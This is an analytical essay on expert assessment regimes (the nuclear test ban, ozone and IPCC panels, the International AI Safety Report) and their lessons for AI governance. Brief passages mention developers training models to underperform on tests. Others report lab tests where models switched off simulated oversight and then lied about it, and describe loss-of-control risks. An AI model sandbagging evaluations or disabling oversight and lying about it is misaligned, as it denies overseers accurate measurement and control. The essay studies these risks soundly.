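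Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no instructions telling the Americans to disagree with the Soviets, and no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. Evaluators at AI institutes could likewise divide along national lines without any minister telling them to.

Later measurements showed that both sides had been partly wrong. An American seismologist had told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. A later formula for the Nevada test site gives a magnitude of about 3.9 for a one-kiloton explosion, roughly halfway between the two delegations' figures. At the main Soviet site the figure is about 4.45, so an explosion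 there would have been easier to detect than even the Soviets claimed. The comparison is rough, because the delegations also argued about which magnitude scale to use. But the Americans were right that decoupling works, though experiments in 1960 found a smaller effect than Latter had calculated.

By 1961 much of the remaining dispute was about inspections. The Americans wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union and the Soviets offered three. Seismologists could not settle the number, because it depended on how much risk of cheating each government would accept. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

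### The Group of Scientific Experts

The dispute benefited seismology. In the early 1960s the US Department of Defense increased its funding for the field more than thirtyfold, and the government set up a standardized network of about 125 stations, most of them abroad. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

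Governments were slower to use this knowledge. Experts met occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva, but two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left a 1973 meeting convinced that such talks would achieve nothing concrete. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that they wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

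The group had to specify which stations an international monitoring system would use, how they would send their data, and what the data centres would do. It did not have to say how much certainty a treaty would need. Its members came from both Cold War alliances and from countries outside them, such as India and Egypt, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. Some worked for government technical bodies much like today's AI institutes. Dahlman, who became chairman in 1983, spent his whole career at the Swedish defence institute, according to the Asan Institute. The group was probably not an epistemic community by Haas's definition, because its members shared methods but did not necessarily want the same policy.

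In 1978 the group proposed that stations send short summaries of every event they detected, and full recordings only on request. For years the Soviets and their allies wanted to move only in small steps. Then, in July 1986, the Soviet ambassador suggested that countries make much more use of full recordings. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by the Norwegian participants Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, traces the change to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The scientists could design a more ambitious system only after a political decision.

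Also in 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had suspended testing the year before, so at first there were no Soviet explosions to record. But the stations showed that Soviet leaders would now allow foreign instruments near a test site.

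A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected the Soviets of breaking it because their largest tests produced such strong seismic waves. Much of the difference between Soviet and American tests came from the rock. The rock at the Nevada test site is geologically young and absorbs a lot of seismic energy, while the older, more stable rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits more of it.

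In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a bomb at their own test site while scientists from the other country measured it with instruments they had brought. The two yields were similar, but a Norwegian station recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Seismologists had recently found that a different type of wave, called Lg, gave a more reliable estimate of yield, and the Lg estimate was consistent with the Soviet explosion being within the limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that the controversy over yields then ended. Measurements from their observatory, NORSAR, helped to clear the Soviets of the American suspicion that they had exceeded the limit, even though much of NORSAR's money came from the US Department of Defense.

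### From trials to a treaty

The group also tested its designs in three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Dates | Participation | What the group tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic readings sent over the world weather service's network to three data centres |
| Second | April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Full recordings sent over faster links to four data centres |
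| Third | From January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries by the end | A complete system with one data centre, in Arlington, Virginia |

The first trial showed a need for better equipment and common standards. After the second, the group concluded that the final system should have only one data centre.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran from 1994 to 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. The negotiators based their list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on those in the third trial, and asked the group to propose a supporting network, which grew to 120 stations. The United States later donated the software from Arlington to the treaty's data centre in Vienna.

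They also decided that member states, not the data centre, would judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The centre locates events and sends the results to the states. Once the treaty is in force, an inspection will need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council.

The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, which have both signed but not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Corden points out that American concerns included whether the country's weapons would stay reliable without tests, as well as verification. The monitoring system works anyway, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

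### Ideas, access and the military balance

Seismologists could show leaders how to verify a test ban but not why they should want one. Adler examines the strategists who supplied some of the reasons. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war with each other, so their leaders relied on experts' theories and models of how one might start and how to prevent it. American strategists argued that even enemies share an interest in a stable balance, in which neither side gains by striking first, and that missile defences could upset that balance.

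In Adler's account, these ideas first shaped American policy and then reached Soviet officials. One route was the Pugwash conferences, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957 and let scientists from East and West meet without speaking for their governments. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, argued for missile defences in talks with President Johnson, but five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. This fits Adler's account, although it does not show that Pugwash caused the change.

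Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) offers a reason why such contacts worked only at some times. He used Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces, and concluded that foreign scientists and activists were sometimes crucial in encouraging moderation. Their influence depended on how the state was organised. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. The 1986 stations are an example, because Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, also advised Gorbachev. As Russian politics became more open, more people could get a hearing, but opponents could also block their proposals more easily.

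The rival view is that arms control followed from the military balance. By the early 1970s neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation, so both had reason to limit an expensive competition whatever their experts thought. They also gave up rather little. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1963 treaty did not hold back the superpowers' weapons development, and the full ban came only after the Soviet collapse. In a popular version of this view, Ronald Reagan's hard line forced the Soviets to change. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) calls that account "conservative mythology".

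The balance of power and the end of the Cold War explain the timing of the treaties better than the scientists' work does. They explain less well why Soviet policy on monitoring shifted quickly in 1986, when the balance of power had hardly changed. They also do not explain the design of the treaty's monitoring system, which the Group of Scientific Experts strongly influenced.

But twenty years of preparation may not have been essential, because experts could work quickly once governments wanted a treaty. Besides seismic monitoring, the treaty provides for three networks that detect sound waves in the air, sound waves in the oceans, and radioactive material in the air. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four methods, largely because of the group. Yet the negotiators agreed on the other three networks within about two years, with much less shared experience,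 partly by copying the seismic one.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas (2019) argues from the nuclear record that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control, and that international norms can slow the spread of military AI. But he expects many military AI systems to remain prone to accidents, which would make promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. His article extends the nuclear argument to AI, but it is not independent evidence for that argument because it draws on Adler's work.

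The biggest difference between nuclear tests and AI is that outsiders can detect a nuclear test without the government's consent, because seismic waves cross borders. After the Cold War, researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that it had registered every test, according to a review by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. An AI model sends out no such signal, so outsiders can't measure what it can do without access to it.

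Evaluators also lack an equivalent of the physics that seismologists share. If a model writes working attack code, evaluators know that it can, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that they set up the test badly. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests, and evaluators would face an argument about hidden abilities much like the one about hidden explosions in 1959. The seismologists failed to agree that year even though they had the same physics and recordings.

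The way the seismologists rebuilt agreement may be more useful. By practising on earthquakes, they could compare methods without revealing anything about their countries' weapons. AI evaluators could do the same with models that anyone can download. If laboratories in London, Washington and Beijing ran the same test on the same model, they could find out why their scores differed before any government had much at stake in the result. In a closer equivalent of the 1988 experiment, each side would test the other's most advanced models, but governments and companies would have to give foreign evaluators access to them.

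Government technical institutes would also need a way to update their findings. In 1958 the experts based their estimates for underground tests on a single nuclear explosion and did not agree on how to revise them. When new data arrived, the Soviets defended the old report as if it were a contract. New AI models appear every few months, so a threshold based on this year's models could be out of date even sooner than the 1958 estimates were.

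## The ozone and climate assessments

The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had no agreed way to revise their estimates. The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, promised to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, with advice from panels of experts. Governments kept much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which they created in 1988. The ozone panels write their own reports, whereas governments meet to approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

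### Ozone science before the treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then goes through two reactions:

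- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

After a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule (O₃), it can react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of molecules.

Scientists found it hard to predict how much ozone the world would lose. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, according to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), and most models included about 150 of them or fewer. Forecasts changed as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, more than 16 per cent in 1979, and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Some of the uncertainty came from not knowing how fast CFC emissions would grow. The projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

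Governments also had several national reviews to choose from, so a government that wanted to wait could usually find some support in one of them. In 1985 Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, organised a joint assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. Its sponsors included UN agencies, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. Its three volumes appeared in 1986, and no government could then point to a rival document of similar weight.

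In April 1987, partway through the treaty talks, the UN Environment Programme brought modellers together to test the same possible controls in their different models. The modellers still disagreed about how much ozone would be lost, but they agreed that a freeze on CFCs would not prevent the loss. This comes close to meeting Haas's test of whether experts share causal beliefs.

British scientists had reported the "ozone hole", a large seasonal loss over Antarctica, in May 1985. Nobody had established its cause when governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, and the negotiators did not base their limits on it, though public alarm may have helped them. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. American position papers from the talks, which Haas cites, define a country's consumption in this way:

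consumption = production + imports − exports − amounts destroyed

Officials could work this out from factory and customs records, without measuring the leaks from millions of refrigerators.

### The panels for science and technology

For the first review, in 1989, governments set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They soon merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The atmospheric science panel reports on what is happening to the ozone layer and what would happen under different controls. The technology panel reports on whether people could do without ozone-depleting chemicals, and has had separate committees for uses such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and fire-fighting. Many of its members are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals.

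The two jobs need different people. An atmospheric chemist can't tell a government whether an electronics factory could clean its circuit boards without CFCs, but an engineer from another factory might already be doing it. A company that insisted it had no alternative would have to defend that claim to people who knew the business equally well.

In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that these technology panels mattered most in turning a 50 per cent cut into a near-total ban. Their members often solved technical problems while assessing them. Governments could then tighten the limits, which enlarged the market for substitutes and gave the next panel more options to report. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 the industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

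Parson's argument is convincing for the years after 1989, but the panels did not exist when governments made the original deal. He gives more weight to the joint scientific assessment for that earlier period. He found that earlier attempts to review the alternatives to CFCs had achieved little, because the companies held most of the knowledge and were using it to fight regulation. They became more willing to share it once they knew cuts were coming.

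### Scientists, costs and companies

Haas credits the 1987 controls to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. He bases this on more than 35 interviews and on documents from the UN Environment Programme and the US State Department. In his account, members persuaded some officials and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their greatest success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the choices open to every other government and company.

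The community included government officials as well as outsiders. A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and Watson along with two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. His membership helps explain how the scientists' views reached the talks so quickly, but it also makes it harder to separate what the experts wanted from what the US government wanted.

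One rival explanation is that the United States stood to gain. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, sets out the government's estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1985 dollars, the Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. A government with those estimates needed little persuading to cooperate. But officials could not have calculated the benefits without the atmospheric scientists' models, so the experts helped to work out what the national interest was.

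DuPont had opposed controls for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and it had its own interests in doing so. American producers faced the prospect of tighter rules at home, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. When Senator John Chafee asked in 1987 whether his bills on CFCs had helped in the negotiations, Benedick said they had. DuPont could also hope to sell substitutes at a higher price. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that scholars who concentrate on states have overlooked companies' technological power, which was unusually important because the ozone problem had a largely technological solution.

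Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for DuPont's later decision to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988 the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA, which included the DuPont scientist Mack McFarland, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its decision nine days later. Its commercial position can't have changed much in those three weeks, though its work on substitutes made the decision easier.

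Britain, home to the large CFC producer ICI, resisted strict controls within the European Community for longer than several of its neighbours. Its government changed its position in 1988, after its own group of scientists had reviewed the evidence twice. Haas's theory would lead us to expect this delay, since the British scientists who wanted strict controls had less access to ministers than their American colleagues. But ICI was also developing substitutes by then, so the comparison does not establish whether scientists' access explains the timing.

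### Why governments kept control of climate science

Climate scientists had also begun by advising governments from outside. After a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, two UN agencies and an international scientific council set up a small advisory group on greenhouse gases. Some of its members and their colleagues later discussed targets and policies, which worried several governments.

Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the IPCC's origins describes a divided American government. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured work towards a treaty, while the Department of Energy doubted the science. They compromised on an assessment by experts whom governments helped choose. This would postpone decisions and keep independent scientists from setting the agenda. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair of the IPCC, wrote on Twitter that an agreement between Ronald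 Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had also helped to create the panel, according to a *Q&A* by the climate news site Carbon Brief on the later American withdrawal from it.

The arrangement let governments restrain the scientists, but it also involved them in the results. A government would find it harder to dismiss a document as the work of activists if its own delegates had gone through it sentence by sentence.

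### From nomination to approval

The IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Its authors assess what other people have published. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and mitigation, meaning ways to reduce emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) describes three stages of review before approval, and the whole process runs roughly as follows:

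1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The scientists whom governments have elected to lead each working group choose among them, with an eye to expertise and regional balance.
3. The authors, who are unpaid, write a first draft, and other experts review it.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft.
5. Governments review the final draft, including a short summary for policymakers.
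6. Delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They accept the full report as a whole, without editing its chapters.

Delegates approve the summary by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, but they can't easily keep a true sentence that a government dislikes.

### The Berlin meeting of 2014

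This happened in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary for the IPCC's fifth assessment. Figures in the draft divided emissions among low-income, lower-middle-income, upper-middle-income and high-income countries. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle group, which included China.

Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement of 2015. The 1992 climate convention had put most of the burden on a fixed list of industrialised countries, and several developing countries feared that a new grouping by income would be used to add them to that list. Their delegates objected to the figures, others defended them, and the meeting could agree only to delete them and some accompanying text.

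The published summary still gave the world total, about 49 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2010. It also said that emissions had grown by 2.2 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010, compared with 1.3 per cent over the previous three decades, and broke them down by gas and by economic sector. The figures by income group remained in the underlying report, including its Technical Summary, which governments do not approve line by line. Nobody had falsified the data or hidden it from specialists, but a minister who read only the summary would learn that emissions were rising faster and not how the rise was divided among income groups.

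Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the text on his subject. He suggested calling the result a summary "by" policymakers rather than "for" them. Navroz Dubash and two others who worked on the report pointed out in the journal Science that choosing how to present emissions data also has political implications. Grouping countries by income and recent emissions draws attention to China, for instance, while adding up emissions since the industrial revolution draws attention to the United States and Europe. Those who objected to the grouping had a reasonable point, though the meeting could have dealt with it by printing both versions.

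### What approval buys, and the American withdrawal

Approved summaries have influenced negotiations, where delegates have trouble disputing text that their own governments approved. In its *Q&A: Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* (2026), Carbon Brief notes that people have credited the fifth assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics recalled that IPCC authors attended the first "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the agreement, and pushed back when countries disputed how far they had fallen short.

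*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) adds that the process of reaching consensus is politically valuable in itself, because it builds relationships among policymakers. But it estimates that each assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and it mentions accusations that the IPCC has made its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

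Recent American policy shows that approving an assessment can do little to bind a later government, which can withdraw its support from the IPCC without disputing any particular sentence. American delegates joined the consensus on the IPCC's sixth assessment, completed in 2023. In early 2025 the Trump administration kept its officials away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, the first that the United States had missed since 1988, and NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported the mitigation working group. On 7 January 2026 President Trump put the IPCC on a list of bodies that it was "contrary to the interests of the United States" to support, in a memorandum that the Federal Register published as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

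Carbon Brief points out that a country can't formally leave the IPCC, since any member of the UN may take part, but it can stop attending, paying and nominating authors. The United States has provided about 30 per cent of voluntary contributions in the panel's history, some $67 million. Universities and other organisations, instead of the government, nominated American scientists for the seventh assessment, and 55 of its authors work at American institutions. They can still influence the chapters, but their government will have no say over the wording of the summaries.

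### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The governments that stayed have failed to agree on when to publish the working group reports. In earlier cycles they settled the timetable within two years. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and by December 2026 they still had none.

Governments disagree about whether the IPCC should finish all three working group reports before the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. Small island states, European governments and many others want it to. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have been the most vocal in asking for more time, and *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists China on their side as well. These countries say that poorer countries need longer to publish research and review drafts, and that the IPCC does not exist to serve the stocktake. *Suspended 65th session of the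 IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that delegates meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed seven possible timetables to four. Two would deliver all the reports by October 2028, and two would leave at least one until 2029. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting without a decision.

Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, because some countries would benefit from late reports, but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate. Before the talks resumed online in December, more than 30 African countries warned of problems with electricity and internet access, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A: How the IPCC narrowly avoided a financial 'precipice'* (2026).

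The dispute has spread to other business. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Germany and France objected in March 2026 that the minutes of past sessions did not identify which countries had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed even counting how many speakers had supported a position, and India argued that the numbers did not matter in a body that works by consensus. The delegates could not agree on the minutes of three sessions and postponed the decision.

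Some countries also objected to budgets that seemed to favour one timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's staff could not have spent money that they already had. In early December governments agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had said in April that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a delay have already got one without governments agreeing to it.

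### What could carry over to AI

The technology panels are probably the most useful part of the ozone model for AI. Engineers from AI companies could serve on such panels with government evaluators and academics, and judge which safeguards work and what they cost. A company that claimed it had no time to test a model before release would have to convince engineers from rivals that did such tests. But CFC producers began sharing what they knew when they expected binding limits, and AI developers in Britain and the United States still work with government testers voluntarily. They may have as little reason to share as DuPont had in 1980.

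The modellers' meeting of 1987, like the seismologists' trials, gives AI evaluators a precedent for comparing methods before diplomats begin to negotiate. Governments could also write regular reviews into any agreement, as they did at Montreal, though they would need them much more often than every four years. The chemistry of CFCs did not change between 1974 and 1990, but findings about AI models soon go out of date, and much of the important research appears outside peer-reviewed journals. A summary of what models can do that took governments five years to approve would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

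Governments could save time by approving the questions in advance and leaving the answers to scientists. Pouget and colleagues propose this for a yearly report on advanced AI, alongside a slower UN process modelled on the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report is already published without line-by-line approval by governments.

The companies' ownership of the evidence would be harder to overcome. James Lovelock, an independent scientist, first found CFCs in the atmosphere with an instrument he had designed himself, and he didn't need a producer's permission to sample the air. AI companies decide who may study their unreleased models, and they hold most of the data on how people use the released ones. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect such data and remove the sensitive details, and they think AI safety institutes are well placed to do this. American companies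 might accept an American institute in this role, but Chinese scientists would then have to trust figures they could not check.

The military value of AI is a further obstacle. Armed forces used ozone-destroying chemicals to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and substitutes could satisfy them because they had no use for the damage to the ozone layer. With AI, a military buyer wants the same ability that creates the danger, such as the ability to break into a computer network.

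A closer precedent may be the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955 in response to fallout from nuclear tests. Both superpowers belonged to it while they were still testing bombs. Governments supply data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. But the committee's procedure does prevent the problem that arose in Berlin. Under the IPCC's rules, either the United States or China could strike out a comparison of American and Chinese models, one of the things other governments would most want to see.

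## The UK institute and the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI, but no international body was ready to produce one. The British government, as host of the summit, commissioned the assessment from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and placed a secretariat for him in its new AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, Britain agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they found a long-term international home for it. In February 2026 the secretariat was still in the institute, which supplied nine of its 14 members. The other five came from Mila, the Montreal AI research institute where Bengio works.

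Bengio therefore got staff who knew the subject. But the Crown owns the copyright in every edition, and an official in Beijing or Washington could easily take the report for a British document, so it mattered a lot who controlled the text.

### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Each government that Britain invited to the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a fuller draft.

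The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the changes. Bengio, the chair, tries to bring the members to agreement and makes the decision himself if he can't. Members who still object may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government modelled these rules on bodies such as the IPCC. However, governments must approve an IPCC summary line by line, while Bengio alone settles the final wording of this report.

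The United States and China therefore cannot strike out sentences, as governments did with the income groups in Berlin, but they have not accepted any either. The UK government described the 2025 edition as "mandated" by more than 30 countries, including both of them. That mandate covered the work, not its conclusions, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it.

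Britain's own influence is harder to judge. Pouget and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the British government had set the procedures unilaterally, although it later described them as agreed by the chair and the panel. The secretariat also advises Bengio on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Litfin, given her interest in who frames the science, would look for influence in this advice. Bengio has written that the government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. He has some power to enforce this, because Britain would risk the public resignation of a prominent foreign scientist if it overruled him.

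### Five publications in 21 months

| Publication | Date | Contributors | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | No input from companies |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts | Wide coverage of risks, with companies among the reviewers |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Smaller writing group | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Smaller writing group | Technical safeguards and risk management |
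| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 experts | Narrower focus on "emerging risks" |

The team wrote the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), in about six months for a summit in Seoul. Bengio kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, but acknowledged that companies had driven most of the recent progress and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition.

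Even a yearly report soon goes out of date. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released test results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard programming and reasoning problems. Bengio (2025) added a note to *International AI Safety Report* warning that AI had gained abilities since his colleagues wrote their risk assessments. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of o3's results was out of reach. Two updates in autumn 2025 helped keep the report current. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered capabilities in October, and a second update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards in November.

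The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and to complement a new UN panel with a broader remit. The narrower scope suited the report's host, UK AISI, which had given up work on bias a year earlier. But the 2026 edition still covers jobs and people's growing reliance on AI, which are not on the institute's list of security risks.

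### Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control

All three main editions classify hacking and biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. In 2024 the experts mentioned the three dangers together, saying that they could emerge as AI advanced and that researchers disagreed about how likely they were. By 2026 the evidence for each looked quite different.

The evidence was strongest for hacking. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-sponsored groups were already using AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of a break-in. Nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues could not tell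 whether AI had made attacks more common, because better detection would also increase the number of reports.

The experts knew more about what AI models could do than about how much they raised the risk of biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Early trials had found little or no difference between people who used AI and people who had only the internet. A newer trial found that AI without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for those involved in making a weapon.

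Governments will find it hard to agree on whether AI helps people build weapons, because scientists often can't share their findings. A researcher who tests this or publishes the results may break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and much of the relevant data is classified.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report still treated loss of control as hypothetical. It defined the term as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the chance. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks, and the report concluded that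 existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. It also reported that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Disagreement without names

The interim report ended with a list of differing views, but only one panel member contributed to it. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, thought the tone "excessively negative" and wanted more on society and human rights. The American and Chinese nominees recorded no disagreement. They may have agreed with the text, or got their changes made earlier, or preferred not to object in public.

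The two full editions have no such list. They describe disagreements in the text, usually as the views of "some experts" and "others". On loss of control, for instance, some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them.

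The International AI Safety Report explains the argument clearly but doesn't say who holds which view. Readers can't tell whether American and Chinese experts divide by nationality, as the seismologists did in 1959. Its publication is therefore weaker evidence of shared causal beliefs than the long list of contributors might suggest.

### A Chinese nominee and no American one

China's government nominated Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, for the first two main editions. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 still listed him as a panel member. Two computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, advised on all three main editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, helped write them. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first full edition. None of the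 three main editions lists CAICT, China's main technical institute for AI, as a contributor, so China's involvement came mainly through academics.

The United States took part in the same way at first. It nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for the first two main editions, and by July 2025 its nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed China, but not the United States, among the countries and organisations that had nominated panel members. Bengio confirmed at the time that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. The officials did not say publicly whether they objected to the content or to international reports of this kind.

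The US government did not back the 2026 edition and might therefore ignore it, but Americans had a large part in it. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write it, and reviewers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The Chinese government backed the report, although Zhipu had dropped out and no mainland Chinese company is listed among the reviewers.

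### Citation and influence

Governments and state media have publicised the report, which is some evidence that they find it useful. In China Daily, Xu stressed that the 2026 edition mentions China's own AI Safety Governance Framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. The article also put China's share of the world's notable AI models in 2024 at 24.2 per cent. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member.

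Neither example shows that the report changed anyone's mind. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. China Daily picked out passages that reflected well on Chinese policy, but that policy would have been the same without the report. It is hard to point to any decision in Washington or Beijing that changed because of the report. An official body taking up the report's ideas would be better evidence, and the nearest case is at the UN.

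### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appoints them. Every UN member state therefore has a say in who sits on the panel, whereas Bengio chooses the writers of the International AI Safety Report himself.

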